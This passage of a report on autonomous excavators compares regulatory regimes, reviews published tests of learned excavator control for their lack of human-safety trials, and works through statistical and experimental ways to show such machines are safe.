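The rules do not provide for four pipe layers working beside the excavator's bucket. The contractor could keep the crew out while the excavator digs, or put an operator back in the cab when the crew goes in. It could also argue that other measures reduce the risk just as much, but that would be difficult while the ministry is still studying mixed work.

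In the United States, the contractor can start work without OSHA's approval. It must follow the ordinary excavation rules and protect its own employees from recognised hazards. If the pipe layers work for a subcontractor, that firm owes them the same duty, although it may know nothing about the kit. The start-up could face a lawsuit after an accident if the product was defective, but no federal workplace rule requires it to prove beforehand that the detector works.

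| Question | European Union | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must happen before work starts? | New assessment of the converted machine | Risk assessments and a site plan with zones | No approval or filing |
| May the crew work within reach? | Only if detection makes it safe and national rules allow it | Not under the standard zones | Yes, if the employer controls the hazard |
| Must an outsider check the detector? | Yes, if it counts as self-evolving | No | No |
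| Who answers first? | Whoever made the modification | The contractor | The employer of the exposed workers |

The contractor could meet much of what all three regimes require by having the excavator and the crew work at different times. The excavator would dig without an operator while the crew is behind a barrier, then shut down with its bucket on the ground before anyone enters the trench. The Japanese panel accepts that a controlled zone can apply for only part of the day. But if the pipe layers need the trench for five hours of an eight-hour shift, the kit can work for only three, and it may no longer pay for itself.

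## What published tests of learned excavators measure and leave out

Under any of these regimes, showing that a driverless excavator is safe requires test results. Companies such as Bedrock keep most of theirs private, so the public evidence about learned control comes mainly from research papers. These papers measure digging in detail but contain very little about what a machine does when a person comes near.

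### Nine papers and their test conditions

The nine papers compared here came from online searches for research on excavators that learn to dig or move material. Each describes its method and at least one test, and six date from 2025 or 2026. Seven come from Baidu, ETH Zurich or Tampere University in Finland, so the sample reflects the work of a few active groups and can't be used to estimate how common each kind of test is.

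Three papers report tests only in simulation. *ExACT* (2024) describes an end-to-end model that turns lidar, camera images and joint positions into movements. In *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (2025), Molaei, Heravi and Ghabcheloo trained a policy to lift rocks with a simulated 66-tonne machine. In *IL-ACT* (2026), Heydari Shahna, Kim and colleagues ran a simulated 30-tonne machine with a combination of conventional feedback control and a policy that imitates operators.

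The other six papers used real hardware. Two are the ETH papers on the *ExT* network and on boulders. Two more, *AES* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2020) and a paper by Song and colleagues, are about Baidu's excavator. The last two are *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues, 2026) and *From Target Selection to Digging* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

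| Paper | What the software learned | Place | Amount of testing | People near | Weather varied | Safety measures reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AES* | Where to dig, and the pattern of human arm movements | Closed field, waste plant, mine | 8 scenarios and a 24-hour run | None described | Rain, but no snow or ice | Emergency stop, human override |
| Song and colleagues | Recognising trucks and terrain | Controlled area, test site | One demonstration, then stop tests | Kept out | No | Stop for objects in the path |
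| *ExACT* | Whole task, by imitation | Simulation | Several digging tasks | No | No | No real machine involved |
| Zhai and colleagues | Digging, dumping and freeing the bucket | Real 12-tonne machine | 6 full cycles | None described | Not reported | None outside the policy |
| Grütter and colleagues | Lifting boulders, by reinforcement learning | Real 12-tonne machine | 40 trials | None described | Not reported | None outside the policy |
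| Molaei and colleagues | Lifting rocks, by reinforcement learning | Simulation | 10 attempts in each of 3 conditions | No | No | Tilt limit in the reward |
| Kadokawa and colleagues | Removing obstacles, by reinforcement learning | Simulation, then a real 12-tonne machine | Two obstacle shapes, one trench | None described | One demonstration in rain | Limits on obstacle size and weight |
| Zhao, Pan and colleagues | Arm motion by reinforcement learning, digging by imitation | Scaled machine | 3 runs of 5 scoops | None described | No | Command watchdog |
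| Heydari Shahna and colleagues | Arm motion, by imitation | Simulation | 100 targets and 88 further runs | No | No | Speed limiter on commands |

None of the nine describes a trial with a person or a mannequin in the working area. Some of the samples are too small to show much about digging. The policy from Molaei and colleagues succeeded in nine of ten attempts under its training conditions, eight with unfamiliar rocks and seven with unfamiliar soil. Differences of one or two attempts in ten could easily be luck, so the test doesn't establish how well the policy handles new ground. Their simulated excavator also responds instantly to every command, and they acknowledge a real one does not.

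They handle tilt better. Unlike the *ExT* network, the policy receives the machine's sideways tilt, and an attempt counts as successful only if the cab stays within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of level in both directions.

The speed limiter in *IL-ACT* is the nearest thing in these papers to a safety layer for the arm. It calculates how far a joint would travel while slowing down, and caps the commanded speed so that the joint can stop before it reaches its limit. With commands at intervals of *T* seconds and a maximum deceleration *a*, the stopping distance from speed *v* is

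$$D(v) = T\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\max(v - n\,a\,T,\;0)$$

At the simulated machine's top swing speed of 0.6 degrees per second, with *T* at 0.1 seconds and *a* at 0.6 degrees per second squared, the cab turns another 0.33 degrees, which would move a bucket 9 metres out by about 5 centimetres. Replacing the joint's limit with the position of the nearest person would give engineers a useful rule for slowing the arm near workers.

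As built, the limiter would not protect anyone beside the machine. The simulated cab can turn indefinitely, so there is no point at which the limiter would stop the swing, and its calculation applies to the command, not to the arm's measured movement. The top swing speed is also about a hundredth of an ordinary excavator's, so a quarter turn takes at least two and a half minutes. Heydari Shahna and colleagues have proposed a protocol for testing a physical machine, with safety supervision and staged commissioning.

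### Obstacle removal learned from simulated particles

Kadokawa's team, from the Nara Institute of Science and Technology and Japan's Public Works Research Institute, wanted an excavator to remove objects from the ground with an ordinary bucket. One scoop is rarely enough, so the machine has to clear soil from around the object, look again and choose the next scoop.

The soil formula that ETH Zurich used estimates the force on a bucket but does not model soil falling away from a buried object. The Japanese team therefore simulated soil as blocks that collide with each other, the bucket and the obstacle. This takes far more computing, and collecting one sample with deeply buried obstacles took about 20 times as long as collecting one with no soil.

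To save time, the team trained the policy in three stages, with an obstacle first on a bare surface, then on a thin layer of soil, and finally among heaps of soil. The policy reached a success rate above 90% within three days, compared with about 20% after a week for a conventional approach.

Before each scoop, the policy receives a map of the ground's height and another that marks the obstacle. It outputs four numbers: two for the scoop's position, one for its depth and one for the length of the drag. Ordinary software turns these into a path of 41 points for the bucket. As with ETH's material handler, a separate program could check that path before the arm moves.

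The policy transferred well from simulation to a real 12-tonne Hitachi excavator, where it removed I-shaped and L-shaped steel objects more than 90% of the time without retraining. A simple controller that aimed at the middle of the obstacle succeeded less than 20% of the time, as did a policy trained with little variation in soil and obstacles. The team also used the policy while digging a 10-metre-long trench, and once in the rain. The policy took about 230 seconds to remove an obstacle, compared with about 100 for experienced operators.

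The policy cannot be the part of the system that protects people nearby, however well it digs. The system takes a new picture only when the bucket is up, and each dig lasts about 40 seconds, in which someone walking at 1.6 metres per second could cover 64 metres. The picture covers a square of 5 by 5 metres in front of the machine, roughly an eighth of the circle that a 12-tonne excavator can reach.

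The reward has two terms:

$$r = r_{\text{success}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{distance}}$$

The first term of the score is −1 after every scoop that leaves the obstacle in place and 0 once the obstacle is gone. The second term is minus the average distance in metres between the bucket and the obstacle. A scoop that passes half a metre away and removes nothing scores −1.1. The score includes no penalty for excessive force.

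Kadokawa and colleagues' method is a reasonable way to teach a machine to remove scrap steel, but they also give digging around buried pipelines as a use for obstacle removal. If the image software marked an exposed pipe as an obstacle, the policy would try to pull it out. The low-level controller might not stop the arm, because it moves on to the next point on the path whenever the arm fails to reach a point within one second. This keeps the work going in stiff soil, but the controller could respond the same way when a pipe holds the bucket back.

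The simulator is of little use for testing whether an excavator would hit small buried pipes, because its blocks of soil are about 20 centimetres across and a plastic gas pipe to a house is about 3 centimetres thick.

Safety limits on the size and weight of obstacles kept the team from using rocks and logs on the real machine, so they tested those in a second simulator. The real tests therefore left out the objects that would do the most harm if they fell from the bucket. The policy also has no way to detect a drop during a scoop. The team leaves slopes to future work, along with safe ways to test what happens when a travelling machine loses communication.

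### Fifteen scoops with a scaled excavator

*From Target Selection to Digging* addresses the related problem that every scoop changes the shape of the pile. In its system, hand-written rules use a lidar map to choose where to dig. A policy trained by reinforcement learning moves the bucket to the pile and carries the load away. Another policy, trained on 104 recordings of human operators, does the digging. A fixed routine empties the bucket.

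The rules for choosing a digging target matter for safety. On undisturbed piles, sensor noise alone caused a method that picked the highest point to move its target by more than 10 centimetres between consecutive maps 300 times in 1,056. The team's method, which waits for several maps to agree before it accepts a new target, jumped that far once in 1,041. A steadier target makes the machine's next movement easier for a bystander to predict, although the team tested the method to improve digging.

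The learned digging policy lifted 6.52 kilograms per scoop on average, compared with 2.68 for a fixed digging motion. In the full test, the system completed three runs of five scoops without human help, taking under 11 minutes in total.

Zhao, Pan and colleagues also recorded 40 completed scoops and three interrupted starts when comparing digging methods. One start was interrupted because the approach to the pile was cancelled, and the other two because the digging policy was not ready. The researchers left these starts out of the payload figures, which is fair because an interrupted scoop has no payload. A safety assessor would start with those three events and ask whether the machine stopped in a safe position each time.

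The system has some good protective features. Before control passes from one policy to another, the software withdraws the first policy's authority and confirms a zero command. The longest handover took 0.26 seconds. A command watchdog, normally a timer that stops a machine when commands stop arriving, covers both policies. The paper reports the handover times but no test of the watchdog.

Testing on a small excavator is a cheap and fairly safe way to find software faults, but it can't show how a full-size excavator stops. This small machine stood still, dug one type of soil and lifted about 6 kilograms at a time, while the ETH excavator moved nearly a cubic metre. The small machine's swing is also electric, while most full-size excavators swing hydraulically.

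### Baidu's 24 hours at a waste plant

Baidu's excavator has by far the longest run of the nine. Waste Today reported in 2021 that the American and Chinese researchers who built it had published their results in *Science Robotics*.

A neural network trained on operators' choices picks where the bucket should enter the pile and how far it should travel. Planning software then looks for an arm path with a low penalty, calculated as a weighted sum of the path's features. The weights are learned from recordings of human operators so that human-like paths get lower penalties. The planner adds further penalties for obstacles such as trucks, but these only discourage bad paths and don't rule them out.

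The team first tested the machine in a closed field, in eight scenarios that combined rocks to remove, obstacles to avoid and puddles to leave alone. In the simplest scenario, the machine took 25.0 seconds to dig and dump a load, compared with 23.6 for a human operator, and filled its bucket more. Its slower swing to the truck, 8.5 seconds compared with 6.2, more than explains the difference in total time, though a slower swing would be an advantage near people.

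A 6.5-tonne machine loaded industrial waste inside a recycling plant for 24 hours with no human help. At 145 scoops an hour, that is nearly 3,500 scoops. The plant is well suited to a driverless machine because the dust can be toxic and the pile can collapse on an operator.

Zhao, Long and colleagues describe this result as 24 "hours per intervention". But the run contained no interventions, so it shows that the machine can work for a day but leaves the average time between interventions uncertain. A system that needed help every 8 hours on average would still have about a 5% chance of working for 24 hours without any. The researchers also had an excavator working at a mine, but they don't report its hours.

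Their software for recognising materials raises the same problem. It classified all 843 test images correctly, which they report as 100% accuracy, but the true error rate could still be as high as one in 280. With one classification per scoop, that would be an error about every two hours.

The 2020 system could trigger an emergency stop if it detected an unexpected object, such as an animal, in its work area. None of the eight scenarios tested this with a person in the work area. The protection also did not cover travelling, so the Baidu team kept people away during the 2023 demonstration in Guangzhou.

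Song and colleagues later added a stop for travelling, which reacts to objects inside a 6-by-4-metre rectangle in front of the excavator. They tested it on a 20-tonne machine, not the 7.5-tonne one from the demonstration.

### Larger reviews of construction robots

Nine papers could give a misleading picture, and larger reviews provide a partial check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Construction Robotics* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) codes 152 examples of construction robots, 75 of which form the core of the review. It examines how much authority the learned software has, what checks it while it runs, and how realistic its tests were. These are better questions than which training algorithm a paper used. The review's public companion site gives no total for field tests and no count of injuries or near misses.

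*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) grades studies of robots in general by their level of real-world success. It includes only work that had some success outside simulation, so it can't show how often policies fail to achieve any. Counting safety outcomes would need a different review that recorded hours of operation, people present, unplanned stops and harm.

### Why the tests leave people out

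Molaei and colleagues call tests with heavy machines "both costly and potentially hazardous", and the Japanese team's limits on obstacles show that these concerns affect what researchers do. *Towards Human-Centered Construction Robotics* (2024) describes a test of a much smaller machine, a learned robot that assists carpenters. Three workers used it in scripted scenarios on an active building site, and they liked the foam on its sharp edges. Foam cannot make a 12-tonne excavator safe, so danger is a convincing reason to keep people away from excavator tests. It does not explain the lack of mannequins, which are cheap and which car testers routinely hit.

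The simulators may be another reason the tests leave out people and buried pipes. *Excavation Autonomy with Resilient Traversability and Handling* (Turkar, Sreedharan and colleagues) describes one that models soil, cameras, lidar and an excavator's movements. It runs on a commercial game engine and lets users import their own environments, so adding human figures should be possible, but getting trustworthy results is harder. Given the same joystick commands, the real excavator travelled 57.4 metres and the simulated one 50.5. The simulator had not yet been tuned to the ground, and a 12% error in driving distance makes it a poor basis for setting a stopping distance. Buried pipes are even harder to include, because simulated soil is often too coarse to contain them.

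Researchers may also leave safety out because journals and conferences reward better digging. All nine papers lead with measures such as success rate, payload or tracking error, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Safety work on other construction robots does get published. *Safety-Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning Control for Human-Robot Collaboration in Construction* (2024) warns that learned collision avoidance lacks theoretical guarantees and struggles in unfamiliar situations. Duan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Deep reinforcement learning-based robot control for efficient and safe construction*, puts a fast safety layer beneath the learned policy and reports tests in simulation and on real robots.

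A likelier explanation is that excavation researchers see protecting people as work to do later. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), a paper in a neighbouring field, reports only simulation results and explicitly describes safeguards as a precondition for going on site.

Companies have most of the field data and publish little of it. They have some reason to keep their records of supervisors' interventions private, since frequent interventions by a cautious supervisor make the machine look bad. This secrecy keeps outsiders from judging commercial machines, but it doesn't explain the gap in university tests.

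There appears to be no public register of incidents with driverless construction machines. In mining, Haight and Burgess-Limerick could count 53 incidents with driverless trucks because Western Australia's regulator publishes summaries. In the United States, employers must report deaths and certain serious injuries to OSHA, but not near misses. There is therefore no public record when a protective stop works, or when a machine fails to stop but the worker jumps clear.

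The incident reports that European law will require for high-risk AI could fill part of this gap. Even a complete list would not give an incident rate unless operators also reported how many hours their machines ran. A useful register would record whether the machine was under remote, programmed or learned control, which software version it ran, and whether anyone was inside its exclusion zone.

### How little an absence of deaths shows

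Suppose a machine's true rate of fatal accidents is λ per hour and stays constant. The chance of no deaths in *N* hours is $e^{-\lambda N}$. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

This result has to be compared with a human rate, but no official source gives deaths per machine-hour. Zhao, Long and colleagues cite about 200 excavation casualties a year in the United States, but their source dates from 2002 and the figure comes without machine-hours. The next table uses an assumed rate of one death per 50 million machine-hours with a human operator, for illustration only.

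| Hours without a death | Highest plausible rate | Multiple of the assumed human rate | Chance of no deaths if the machine is 100 times as dangerous as a crewed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 in 8 hours | 6 million | Over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours | 5,000 | 94% |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 hours | 150 | 14% |
| 150 million | 1 in 50 million hours | 1 | Practically zero |

Even if Bedrock's machines had run for 30,000 hours without an operator, a clean record would be almost no evidence that they were safe, because a machine 100 times as dangerous as a crewed one would very probably have the same record.

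A fleet of 1,000 excavators, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need 75 years to reach 150 million hours. The software would change many times in that period, and hours with an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. Hours spent digging in an empty field are also weak evidence about the same machine at a crowded trench.

At the assumed fatality rate for crewed machines, the chance of any death in 30,000 hours is about 0.06%. A fatal accident in that time would therefore be strong evidence that the machine was more dangerous than a crewed one, while the absence of one would be far less informative.

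### Evidence that arrives sooner

If crewed excavators had a near miss every 500 hours, they would have about 60 in 30,000 hours. If driverless machines had 30 in the same number of hours, a difference that large would occur by chance alone well under 1% of the time.

The main difficulty is recording near misses fairly, because a driverless machine's own log leaves out the people it failed to detect. Cameras or worker tags independent of the machine would give a better record. A near miss could then be defined as any moment when someone is within 3 metres of a bucket moving faster than a set speed, whether a person or software is in control. Fewer near misses still wouldn't guarantee fewer deaths, because a detector might detect every standing worker but always miss the rare person lying on the ground.

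Staged tests with mannequins get at that weakness directly. The rate of deaths depends on how often people approach (*a* times an hour), the share of approaches the system misses (*m*) and the share of misses that kill someone (*k*):

$$\lambda = a \times m \times k$$

A tester could combine four postures, four levels of dust or light, three kinds of clothing and three directions of approach in 144 ways. Running each combination 20 times would take 2,880 trials, or 96 hours (twelve working days) at two minutes a trial. If there were no misses, the miss rate *m* would be below about one in 960. If people approach twice an hour and one miss in 100 is fatal, there would be fewer than about one death per 48,000 hours.

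That limit is tighter than 30,000 hours of work without a death can give, and it takes a tiny fraction of the time to establish. It is still a thousand times the assumed human rate, and it depends on a guess about what share of misses would be fatal. The average can also hide a high miss rate in particular conditions. Twenty trials without a miss in one combination of conditions, such as a crouching figure in thick dust, show only that the system misses fewer than about 14% there. Testers should therefore spend most of their trials on the hardest conditions.

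Mannequins don't reproduce how people behave around a machine, such as whether they walk up to an excavator because it has stopped. Virtual reality can help researchers study this behavior without putting anyone at risk. *Trustworthy AI and Robotics and the Implications for the AEC Industry* (2021) describes an experiment in which people wearing headsets did a construction task with a simulated robot. They felt safer when the robot had a separate working area. The experiment measured feelings, but the same set-up could record how close people go and how long they wait before approaching.

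In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault and measure whether the machine stops, how quickly, and in what position. They might cover a lens with mud, freeze a camera's picture, delay the valve commands or cut the radio link. *IL-ACT* includes a mild form of this in simulation, with sensor noise and disturbed hydraulics. On a real excavator, a crew could run dozens of these tests in a few days with nobody inside the exclusion zone.

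Fault injection would have been useful for the programmed machines in the Australian accidents. At Wilpinjong, unplugging the excavator's tracking unit before the shift would have shown that the dozers kept working without its position. At the mine where two trucks restarted, rehearsing the wireless failure could have revealed that removing the last safety bubble set them moving. Fault injection finds only the failures that somebody thinks to try, so past accidents and near misses are a good source of failures to test.
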